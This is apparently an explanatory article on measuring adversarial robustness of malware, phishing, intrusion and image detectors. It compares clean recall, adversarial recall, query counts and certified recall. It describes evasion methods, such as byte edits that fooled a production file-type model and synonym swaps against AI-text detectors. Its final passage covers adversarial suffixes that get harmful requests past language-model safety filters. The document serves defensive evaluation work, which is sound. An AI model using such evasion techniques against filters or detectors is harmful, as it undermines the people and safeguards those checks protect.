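Even worst-case recall is ordinary recall, measured on whichever population of files gives the lowest recall among those attackers could create by altering each malicious file within a set limit. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves a general version of this for attackers who can move each input by up to a fixed distance. Under mild conditions, the average worst-case loss equals the highest ordinary loss on any distribution that such an attacker could produce. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) studies the conditions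 under which this definition of adversarial risk agrees with several others.

Developers can't collect this population before they have a detector, because it contains a version of each file that the detector misses, wherever one exists. A detector that misses different versions therefore needs a different test set. Gilmer and colleagues explain this in terms of who moves first. If attackers commit to a procedure that does not depend on the detector, their files follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. No fixed distribution exists if attackers adapt to the detector. They treat adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target.

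Experiments by Jurečková and colleagues show how quickly an adversarial test set can go out of date. For the DCRat malware family, 96% of the altered files evaded the ordinary detector. After the researchers retrained the detector on altered files and attacked it again, 90% still evaded it. When they repeated the cycle, the attack produced 155 new evading files in each of three rounds, even though each new detector had trained on all the evading files from earlier rounds. The attack stopped working only after those three rounds.

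The right test set also depends on the attack, because an evaluator can include only the altered files that some attack has found. One of the vehicle study's gradient methods found thousands of misses that the other two did not. Uesato and colleagues point out that a clean test set gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss, while the loss under a particular attack is biased below the worst-case loss. Measured clean recall can thus be too high or too low by chance, and testing more files reduces the error. Measured adversarial recall tends to overestimate worst-case recall, and a larger test set does not correct this if the attack stays the same.

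Changing the test set also doesn't account for repeated attempts. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that a held-out test assumes inputs are independent and come from one distribution, and that attackers break both parts of this assumption. Adding altered files to the test set addresses only the change in distribution. Recall on any fixed set still counts each file once, even if an attacker would repeatedly send the one that got through.

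## Does high clean recall ever indicate robustness?

Clean recall is measured only on unaltered items, and published comparisons show no dependable link between how well detectors do on clean data and how well they do under attack. Whether the two go together depends on which models are compared and how much the attacker is allowed to change.

### Three network intrusion detectors

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked whether high accuracy on ordinary traffic reliably indicates robustness. They used about 1.2 million recorded network flows, each summarizing one exchange between devices. About 27% of the flows were harmless, and the rest came from 11 kinds of attack, such as port scans and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. Each flow had 30 features, including its duration,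 the number of packets and the gaps between them.

The researchers trained a random forest and two neural networks to identify the type of traffic. They call one network a convolutional neural network (CNN), although its layers are fully connected. The other is an LSTM, which is designed for sequences, but they gave it each flow as a single time step. They altered the test flows with two gradient methods, one that takes a single step and one that takes 40 smaller steps. Each feature could change by at most 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on flows altered to fool the CNN.

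| Attack | Largest change per feature | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.06% | 99.36% | 99.98% |
| One step | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| One step | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| One step | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 40 steps | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

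At the smallest change, the models rank in the reverse order of their clean accuracy. The forest lost 73 points, even though the attack targeted a different model. Larger changes made little further difference to it. The neural networks lost accuracy gradually. The CNN did better than the LSTM at the smallest change but slightly worse at the two larger ones.

Accuracy in this study differs from recall on malicious traffic. A model that mistakes one kind of attack for another is marked wrong, even though it would still raise an alarm. The researchers also altered the harmless flows, which an intruder would have little reason to do, and the neural networks lost the most accuracy on those. Their recall on malicious flows may therefore have fallen less than the accuracy in the table.

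The forest probably did worse than the table suggests. A model that labelled every flow harmless would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an average F1 score of about 0.11, both very close to the forest's results. If the forest labelled nearly every flow harmless, its recall on malicious flows was near zero. The match isn't perfect, because Raj and colleagues report that the forest still recognised brute-force attacks better than other kinds.

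Raj and colleagues blame the forest's sharp cut-offs, which a tiny change in one feature can cross. But extra trees, a close relative of the random forest, held up much better in the vehicle study. Another possible explanation is that the forest learned to tell the attacks apart by timestamp. The features include a timestamp and an identifier for each flow, and each attack may have been recorded at a different time. Raj and colleagues did not test the forest without those features.

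The altered flows may not be true adversarial samples either. Raj and colleagues describe the changes as ones an attacker could plausibly make, but they also write that all their attacks would produce broken packets.

Three models on one dataset can't establish a trend, and the studies described earlier show other patterns. Montaruli and colleagues' three models for Python packages ranked in the same order before and after the attack. In the vehicle study, the decision tree and extra trees had the same clean recall in one scenario but very different recall under the same attack. Nobody could have predicted these patterns from the clean results.

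### Clean and robust accuracy in 186 image classifiers

The largest set of comparable results comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist attack. It lists each model's accuracy on ordinary images and its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The models fall into four groups, based on the dataset and the change an attack is allowed to make to each image. One of the datasets is CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

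| Images and permitted change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
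| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leader in every group uses MeanSparse, a method from 2024. The leaderboard had no newer models when Bunzel compiled the results in July 2026, so better ones may exist.

In this collection, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together. The ten most robust models in each group average 4 to 11 points more clean accuracy than the rest, probably because larger networks and better training improve both. But the link is loose. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest clean accuracy (95.2%) under the per-pixel limit is not the most robust.

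The pattern reverses when ordinary models are included. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 99.5% of clean images right, more than any model on the leaderboard, but ordinary networks get almost none right under attacks of this size. Clean accuracy is therefore a rough guide to robustness when all the models have had adversarial training, but it is misleading when some have not.

### What adversarial training costs on clean data

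A robust model's clean accuracy means little without a comparison. If an adversarially trained model classifies 84% of ordinary images correctly, the training may have lowered its accuracy by two points or ten, and Bunzel points out that papers rarely report which. To estimate the drop, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary counterpart from that of each robust model. A negative result means the robust model does worse on clean data.

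The size of the gap depends on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the first group are on average 12.0 points worse than the best ordinary classifier ever listed. Part of that gap is unrelated to adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifiers often use stronger architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared each model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, which reduced the average gap to 7.6 points.

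For about half of the robust models, no one had published a result for an ordinary model with the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related architecture. Among exact matches, robust models score lower than their ordinary counterparts by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 under the limit on total change, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. At best, a robust model beat its counterpart by 0.4 points.

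These are estimates, because the ordinary results come from separate publications with their own training methods. About a quarter of the robust models in the two groups with the 8/255 limit also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. The comparison can't show whether that loss is unavoidable, as in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, or whether better training could remove it.

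The effect of adversarial training on clean recall can differ a lot between detectors. It did not lower the clean recall of Montaruli and colleagues' XGBoost model, but it lowered that of Sun and colleagues' face detector by 17 points on one of their two generated sets. A developer therefore has to measure the change on their own detector, at the same false positive rate before and after training.

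### Do real attackers optimise against the model?

Many practitioners doubt that such attacks matter outside the laboratory. Raj and colleagues assume an attacker who can see inside the CNN and edit features at will. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is unrealistic for network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the deployed model or query it freely, and the features constrain one another. The paper treats simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the more practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that earlier reviews of adversarial attacks had not considered that modern detectors keep changing.

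In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

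In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, which consist of several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and the final verdict is not immediate. An attacker has to get past every layer, so fooling one model may achieve nothing.

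Their underlying argument is that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. Researchers rarely measure either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

The evidence has gaps. An incident database would probably not record how an attacker produced a particular file. The 9,000 pages were those with uncertain detector scores, so any page that evaded the detector completely would be missing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An argument based on cost also weakens as attack tools become cheaper.

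Gilmer and colleagues had raised a related objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game* (2018). More than fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system that would limit an attacker in this way. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind.

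An attacker who isn't limited to small changes may be more dangerous. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had resisted many attempts to fool it with small changes. When they changed only the background around each digit, it got none right. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model.

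The objection gives a reason to doubt that gradient attacks predict what criminals will do, but it doesn't justify relying on clean recall, because a clean test set contains neither crude nor optimised alterations. A defender who accepts the objection should test against crude alterations.

Field evidence supports this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 real phishing pages and used them to test seven detectors that compare a page's logo or screenshot with those of known brands. All seven did worse than their developers had reported. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers often made simple changes, such as removing the logo or altering its colour. Some also exploited how a detector works, for example by leaving out the login form it looks for.

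In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Each message had got past every security layer in place. Recall can't be calculated from a collection that contains only misses, but the collection confirms that evasion is a practical problem even if few attackers study the model.

Optimised attacks can also be the easiest option for an attacker. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients. But Google had published the model it was running, and misleading it was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind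 it. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, and the files still worked.

The researchers also got a malicious PDF delivered to one of their own accounts. That test used a single file and required them to get around other checks, so it doesn't show how often an attack on the whole system would succeed. Google has since deployed a hardened version. Even an attacker with ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

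Google adopted Magika because it had higher precision and recall on many important file types, but those metrics did not reveal that altering a few bytes could make it misidentify a file.

### Ordinary change over time

Recall also falls when data change for reasons unrelated to evasion. Ji and colleagues found that Phishpedia, one of the seven detectors, caught 87.97% of pages that imitated brands it had learned, but only 70.47% of the whole collection. These figures imply that it caught about 31% of pages that imitated other brands. Phishpedia had no logos for those brands, so attackers could often get past it without disguising their pages.

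Old reference data had a similar effect. Before the researchers added newer logos for brands Phishpedia already covered, it caught 74.46% of the pages imitating those brands, 13.5 percentage points less than afterwards. Its false positive rate was also high, at 16.24%. PhishIntention, a related detector that also checks for login forms, flagged none of the legitimate pages but caught only 52.68% of the phishing pages.

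A tester can separate the effect of change over time from the effect of evasion by measuring recall on malicious files from the original source, on newer malicious files that nobody has altered to evade detection, and on those same newer files after an attack. If the invented detector scored 99%, 85% and 20%, change over time would account for 14 points of the fall and evasion for 65.

The second measurement is the hardest to get right, because some newly collected files will already contain evasive changes. In Ji and colleagues' pages, a missing logo could be a deliberate trick or careless copying. As far as Montaruli and colleagues could tell, the drop on live Python packages in their study was mostly of the ordinary kind.

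The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Newer logos recovered much of Phishpedia's recall without any change to its design, but they would not help it detect a page with no logo. Random changes to old data are a poor substitute for new data. Raj and colleagues simulated ordinary change by adding noise to the features and making rare kinds of attack ten times as common, but neither change would show how a detector handles a kind of attack it has never seen.

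### When clean recall is enough

Clean recall adequately predicts recall in deployment when nobody who supplies the inputs gains from a miss. For example, nobody is trying to get cracked bottles past an inspection camera on a production line, so the camera's developers mainly need test data that match current production.

High clean recall comes close to being enough for some malware classifiers, because attackers have little reason to evade them. Gilmer and colleagues mention classifiers that sort files already known to be malicious, so that each reaches the right expert. An attacker gains little by confusing the sorter, because the defender already has the file. Gilmer and colleagues also mention detectors for known malware families whose users are unsophisticated and have little financial reason to evade detection. Clean recall is a less reliable guide for these detectors, because one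 that starts to block a profitable campaign gives the campaign's operators a reason to adapt.

Recall may also stay high against a motivated attacker if the detector's cues are too hard to change, but recall on clean data can't show that they are.

Low clean recall shows that a detector is weak even against attackers who alter nothing. PhishIntention, for example, missed nearly half of real phishing pages.

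Clean recall is not enough to judge a detector by when attackers profit from each item that gets through, can alter items easily and can find out which ones passed. Spam, phishing and malware often meet all three conditions. In such cases, small differences in clean recall should matter little when choosing between detectors. In Raj and colleagues' study, the three models were less than one percentage point apart on clean data and nearly 70 points apart after the smallest one-step attack.

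The conditions in which a model is used can also change while the model stays the same. Magika's developers had warned that they did not design it to resist adversarial samples. This limitation hardly matters when identifying ordinary files, but it became a security weakness once Gmail used Magika to decide which scanner should examine an attachment.

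## Which measures show the weakness?

A measure can reveal the weakness only if it depends on how the classifier handles altered samples. Recall under attack shows this directly. Researchers also report the same results as an attack success rate, a ratio, a distance or a number of queries, and they have proposed scores that don't require an attack. Only a proof can show that no permitted alteration would evade the classifier.

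### Recall under a named attack

The hypothetical detector catches 240 of 1,000 adversarial samples, so its adversarial recall is 24% at a false positive rate of 1%. The tester sets the threshold using unaltered harmless files and does not lower it after the attack, because a lower threshold would raise recall but also cause more false alarms.

Recall alone can make a weakened classifier look better, so the false positive rate matters too. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on files in which they had corrupted some bytes at random. As the share of corrupted bytes rose from zero to 40%, recall rose from 99.26% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 98.70% to 65.54%. The false positive rate, inferred from the published figures, rose from about 2% to 68%, because the network was flagging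 most corrupted files, harmful or not.

Adversarial recall is the most useful single measure for a defender because it is the share of an attacker's files that the detector would still catch. But each figure covers only one attack at one budget, and a weak attack makes the detector look more robust than it is.

### Success rates, ratios and drops

The attack success rate is usually the share of detected items that evade detection after the attack. The invented detector caught 990 malicious files and the attack got 750 of them through, so the rate is 750 / 990, or 75.8%. If the attacker alters only files that the detector had caught, then

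adversarial recall = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate),

which gives 0.99 × (1 − 0.758) = 0.24.

The formula can fail if the tester also alters the files that the detector had missed, because an alteration sometimes makes a missed file easier to catch. It also fails if the tester divides by all the malicious files instead of the detected ones. Dividing by all of them changes the invented detector's rate only slightly, to 76%, but makes a large difference for a weak detector. The table adds one that catches 30% of malicious files, and the earlier detector that kept most of its recall under attack. All three have a false positive rate of 1%.

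| | First detector | Second detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| Adversarial recall | 24% | 87% | 28.5% |
| Attack success rate, detected files only | 75.8% | 12.1% | 5% |
| Attack success rate, all files | 76% | 13% | 71.5% |
| Adversarial recall ÷ clean recall | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The weak detector misses 70% of malware even without an attack, yet it has the best ratio and the lowest attack success rate among detected files. The relative drop, which is the fall in recall divided by clean recall, can also favor a weak detector. It equals the attack success rate when the attacker alters only detected files.

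Adversarial recall on its own can overstate the effect of an attack. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2024) notes that a model can have low accuracy under attack simply because it is weak without one, and therefore also measures the drop in accuracy. This works as long as the tester publishes both the drop and the accuracy under attack.

Sun and colleagues rate their detectors of AI-generated faces by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so a detector that the attack did not affect would score 1. An adversarially trained version of DIRE scored 1.58 on a set of real photographs from outside its training data. It classified 40.47% of the attacked photographs correctly but only 25.60% of the unaltered ones, so it wrongly flagged about three quarters of the unaltered photographs as AI-generated. On another set of photographs, the same version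 was right 99.96% of the time with or without an attack, and scored only 1.00.

Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, measure the relative drop in F1 score under attack for classifiers of network traffic. Every model trained only on the original data had a drop of 100% on all three rare kinds of intrusion they tested, so the measure did show a complete collapse. After they added artificial samples to the training data, one neural network had a drop of −337.5% on one kind of intrusion, which means its F1 score under attack was 4.375 times its clean score. Since an F1 score cannot exceed 1, the clean score was at most 1 / 4.375, or 0.23. A classifier with a clean score of 0.9 could not do better than −11%. Basuki and Kurniasih advise caution with the extreme values and suggest that the network had memorised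 the output of the program that made both the artificial training samples and the attack samples.

Subtracting the two recalls, like dividing them, can make the detector that catches more texts under attack look worse. When Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms, Binoculars lost 44 percentage points of recall and RADAR lost 8, but Binoculars still caught almost twice as many AI-written texts as RADAR.

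Some researchers combine several measures into one score. AURORA, the framework in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), combines two success rates, both adjusted for the size of the change, with a measure of overall performance loss. One version averages over all attacks. The other uses the most effective attack for each objective, so its score is always lower or equal. This stricter version is more relevant to a defender who may face a capable attacker. Neither version shows how many malicious files would get through, so a composite score can't replace adversarial recall.

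### Recall at different budgets

A detector that does well against small changes to a file may do badly against larger ones. Suppose the attacker's budget is the amount of data they may add to a file, and the attack on the invented detector added up to 10 kilobytes. The table compares that detector with another at this budget and at smaller ones.

| Data the attacker may add | Recall of first detector | Recall of rival |
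|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1 kilobyte | 92% | 70% |
| 5 kilobytes | 61% | 50% |
| 10 kilobytes | 24% | 40% |

The first detector is 22 points better at 1 kilobyte and 16 points worse at 10 kilobytes. A tester could make either detector look better by publishing only one of these rows. The ranking of Raj and colleagues' two neural networks also reversed as the permitted change grew.

A robustness curve plots a model's recall, or its accuracy, against the strength of the attack. Some researchers summarize the curve as the area under it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that this area depends on the model's accuracy before any attack, so it can't fairly compare models whose initial accuracy differs. For example, a detector with 50% recall on clean data can't reach more than half the maximum area, however well it resists attack.

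### The smallest successful change

The same information is available file by file. Let r(x) be the smallest change that gets file x past the detector, with r(x) = 0 if the detector misses the unaltered file. Recall at budget b is the share of malicious files for which r(x) is greater than b. The rival detector has a recall of 50% at 5 kilobytes, so its median r(x) is 5 kilobytes. The first detector's median is between 5 and 10 kilobytes.

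*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists several measures of this kind, including the average distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary. An average can hide a large group of fragile files. If every file withstands changes of up to 5 kilobytes, the average is 5 kilobytes. The average is the same if half the files withstand only 0.1 kilobytes and the other half withstand 9.9, but an attacker who can change up to 1 kilobyte would then get half of the files past the classifier.

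Measured distances tend to be too large, because a smaller change might also have worked. If an attack succeeds by changing 5 kilobytes, 4 might have been enough. Distance in bytes also may not reflect an attacker's effort. Adding a megabyte of padding may take no more effort than adding a kilobyte, while changing ten bytes of working code may take a lot. For images, the survey also describes a "destruction rate", the share of adversarial samples that stop working once someone prints or photographs them. A success rate measured only on digital files would count those samples as evasions.

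### Queries per evasion

An attacker who cannot see inside the detector has to submit files and observe the results, so testers also count these queries. In the study by Jurečková and colleagues, the attack on the detector for the Mokes malware family needed about 16 queries per successful evasion before adversarial training and 932 after one round. For the Strab family, the average rose from 31 to 3,118 after several rounds. But the published evasion rates are consistent with only one of 53 malicious Strab test files still evading detection, so the 3,118 figure seems to come from a single file.

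The average also leaves out queries made on files that never evade detection. Suppose the 750 successful evasions of the invented detector took 40 queries each, and the attacker gave up on each of the other 240 detected files after 1,000. The average per success is 40, but the attacker made 270,000 queries in total, or 360 per evasion. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting recall at several query limits, as with other budgets.

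Requiring many queries gives no protection against an attacker who prepares files against a substitute model and sends the classifier only the finished versions. The query count also doesn't measure human effort, which matters more for some targets, such as safety filters on language models.

### Random changes

A tester can alter items at random instead of searching for an alteration that fools the classifier. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the "probabilistic robustness" of an input as the probability that the classifier still gets it right after a random change of limited size. Averaging this probability over malicious items gives an average-case recall.

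Average-case recall can't be lower than worst-case recall for the same set of permitted changes, because a detector that flags every version of a file also flags a random one. Average-case recall is usually a little below clean recall, because random changes make the detector miss some files it would otherwise catch, but MalConv's recall rose.

Suppose the invented detector flags every version of 240 malicious files and no version of the 10 it missed from the start. It misses one in 1,000 versions of each of the other 750. Average-case recall is then 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.999, or 98.9%, but worst-case recall is 24%.

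An attacker who can try k random versions of each file needs only one to evade the detector. If p(x) is the share of versions of file x that the detector flags, recall after k independent tries is the average of p(x)ᵏ over all files. This equals average-case recall when k is 1 and moves closer to worst-case recall as k grows.

| Random versions tried per file | Share of files with every version flagged |
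|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 24.0% |

A directed attack would usually get there with far fewer tries.

There are other ways to define a middle ground between average-case and worst-case performance. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) cites 2021 work by Rice and colleagues that treats the two as ends of one scale. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to withstand most changes instead of all of them. If a tester tolerated errors on up to 1% of the versions of each file, the invented detector would score 99%.

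Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, tested networks on CIFAR-10 with both random noise and a gradient attack. An ordinary network classified 95.01% of unaltered images correctly, 93.49% of images with random noise and none under the attack. An adversarially trained network scored 87.14%, 87.08% and 47.32% on the same three tests. The ordinary network therefore did better on the noise test, even though it failed completely under attack. The noise test gave some warning on handwritten digits, where the noise was much stronger and the ordinary network scored 85.32%, compared with 97.70% for the adversarially trained one.

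*PRBench* compares 229 image classifiers trained in 13 ways. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes as well as to attacks. Training methods designed for random changes kept more accuracy on clean images but resisted attacks less well. So a good result on random changes does not imply a good result under attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that average-case robustness is often the more practical measure, because many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable when the changes come from a scanner, a camera or a compression program, but not when they come from an attacker, who searches for the rare failures.

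### Scores that need no attack

Attacks take time to run, and the result depends on which attack the tester picks. Several researchers have therefore proposed scores calculated from ordinary or randomly altered inputs.

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, measure how well a network separates its classes. They take the list of numbers that the network computes for each test input in one of its last layers and group the inputs by the class the network assigns. IntraD is the average distance from an input to the centre of its group. InterD is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. The Robustness Difference Index is

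RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

RDI lies between −1 and 1. If InterD is 10 and IntraD is 4, RDI is 0.6. The idea is that tight, widely separated groups leave inputs far from the decision boundary, so an attacker has to make a larger change.

ROBY, a score from 2022, uses almost the same quantities. For each pair of classes, it rescales the spread within each class and the distance between their centres, then adds the two spreads and subtracts the distance. Lower values are meant to indicate a more robust model. For the neuron coverage change rate (NCCR), Pu and colleagues add small random noise to an input and measure how much the outputs of the network's units change. They consider a network with smaller changes more robust.

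The evidence for RDI looks impressive at first. Song and colleagues tested it on five image datasets, with six or seven networks on each. On every dataset, RDI ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. The two rankings also matched for five speech recognition models under a single attack. A random ranking of six networks would match only once in 720 times, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. Computing RDI took about 4 seconds per network, compared with 133 for one standard attack.

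The match may still not hold for other models or attacks. The ranking tests used standard network designs, and accuracy under attack was at most about 50%. Adversarial training nearly always raised RDI, but that comparison only separates networks that had this training from those that didn't. RDI also can't be converted into recall. Under attacks with the same limit on how much they could change an image, one network with an RDI of 0.66 on handwritten digits had an accuracy of 27%, while another with 0.62 on pictures of clothing had 31%.

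ROBY did much worse in these tests. Song and colleagues attribute this largely to the rescaling, which makes values for different networks hard to compare. They were promoting a rival score, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, two formulas built from similar distances gave very different rankings, which suggests that a score's success depends on the details of its formula.

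Pu and colleagues had much less evidence. They compared three networks on each of two datasets, using one attack. Two of the three had undergone adversarial training, and the ordinary network had the highest NCCR on both datasets. If NCCR were unrelated to robustness, this would still happen by chance one time in nine.

RDI can rise while recall under attack falls, as it does for the earlier detector that adds up weak cues. This example treats the detector's total as the network's output and uses equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. With 100 cues, RDI is about 0.40 and recall under attack is 31%. With 10,000 cues, RDI rises to 0.84 because the two groups are much further apart relative to their spread, but recall under attack drops almost to zero. RDI measures distances inside the model, where a small change to a file can produce a large shift if it affects many cues at once.

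RDI and ROBY, like the area under the ROC curve, use only unaltered test data, so they can't distinguish two detectors that differ only on altered files.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models' scores on many benchmarks with their accuracy under attacks of three strengths. The correlation varied widely between benchmarks, and for some it changed significantly as the attack grew stronger. Song and colleagues suggest using RDI directly in training, but that could further weaken RDI's link to robustness, since a network might learn to separate its groups without becoming harder to attack. For now, such scores may help a developer decide which models to attack first, but they are not evidence that a model will withstand the attack.

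### Certified recall

Certified recall is the share of malicious items for which someone has proved that the detector flags every permitted version. Suppose a tester can prove this for 150 of the 1,000 malicious files. Certified recall is 15%, and since an attack has already reduced recall to 24%, worst-case recall must be between the two. The other 90 files that survived the attack are undecided. In general,

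certified recall ≤ worst-case recall ≤ adversarial recall.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. At the time, no exact method had worked on more than moderately large networks. Their own method is conservative, but it works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's verdicts. It has three steps:

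1. Make many copies of the input and add independent random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies and take a majority vote. This vote is the "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original.
3. Let p be the probability that the original classifier flags a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier flags every version of the input within a distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

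Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No change smaller than 0.58 can reverse the vote, whatever method the attacker uses.

The proof works because the noisy copies of an input overlap heavily with the noisy copies of its neighbours. Cohen and colleagues showed that the original classifier that loses votes fastest as the attacker moves the input has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. A move of length t reduces its share of votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so in the example, a move of 0.3 leaves at least 87% of the votes and a move of 0.58 leaves at least half.

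More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double R if p stayed at 0.99, but if the extra noise lowered p to 0.80, R would shrink to 0.42. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the original classifier on noisy images.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 the same label, the method can certify only about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

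The guarantee also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered ImageNet images and certifiably right within that radius on 49%. For a radius of 2.0, the figures were 57% and 19%. These radii cover only small changes. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 or a thousand by 8 each, and a certificate gives no information about changes beyond its radius.

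### A certificate for malware

Although limits on the size of a change suit malware poorly, Giri and colleagues adapted smoothing to the 2,381 features that EMBER computes from a Windows program. They make 50 copies of each file's features, and in each copy they set a random fifth of the feature groups to zero and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. The radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. In their illustration, 90 of 100 copies are labelled malicious, which gives a lower limit of about 0.78. With σ = 0.3, the radius is 0.23.

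The formula does not appear to be valid here. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes noise on every feature, but this method adds noise to only about 8% of the features in each copy. Suppose a classifier flags a file if one particular feature is either zero or at least 5, and a malicious file has a value of exactly 5. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, zero in 20% and noisy in 8%, so about 96% of the copies are labeled malicious. If 48 of 50 copies are, the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. But if the attacker lowers the feature to 4.999, only about 24% of the copies are still labeled malicious, and the file evades detection. With noise on every feature, only half the copies of the original file would have been labeled malicious, and it would have received no certificate.

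A real detector uses many features and may be less fragile than this one. But Giri and colleagues' main model consists of decision trees, which compare individual features with cut-offs in the same way. Without a valid proof, the model's radius is not certified.

The study's other tests do not fill the gap. An automatic rewriting tool left the ordinary model's recall at 99.80%, so it was a very weak attack. Adding random noise to 40% of the feature groups reduced recall on the rewritten files to 84.14% for the ordinary model, but only to 99.60% for the smoothed model. This is good evidence of the smoothed model's average-case robustness, but the noise was not chosen to evade either model.

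### Erasing what an attacker added

A certificate can also come from undoing the attack. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues did this for filters that check requests to a language model in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). An attacker may try to get a harmful request past a filter that would otherwise catch it by appending a string of tokens, the words or word fragments a language model reads.

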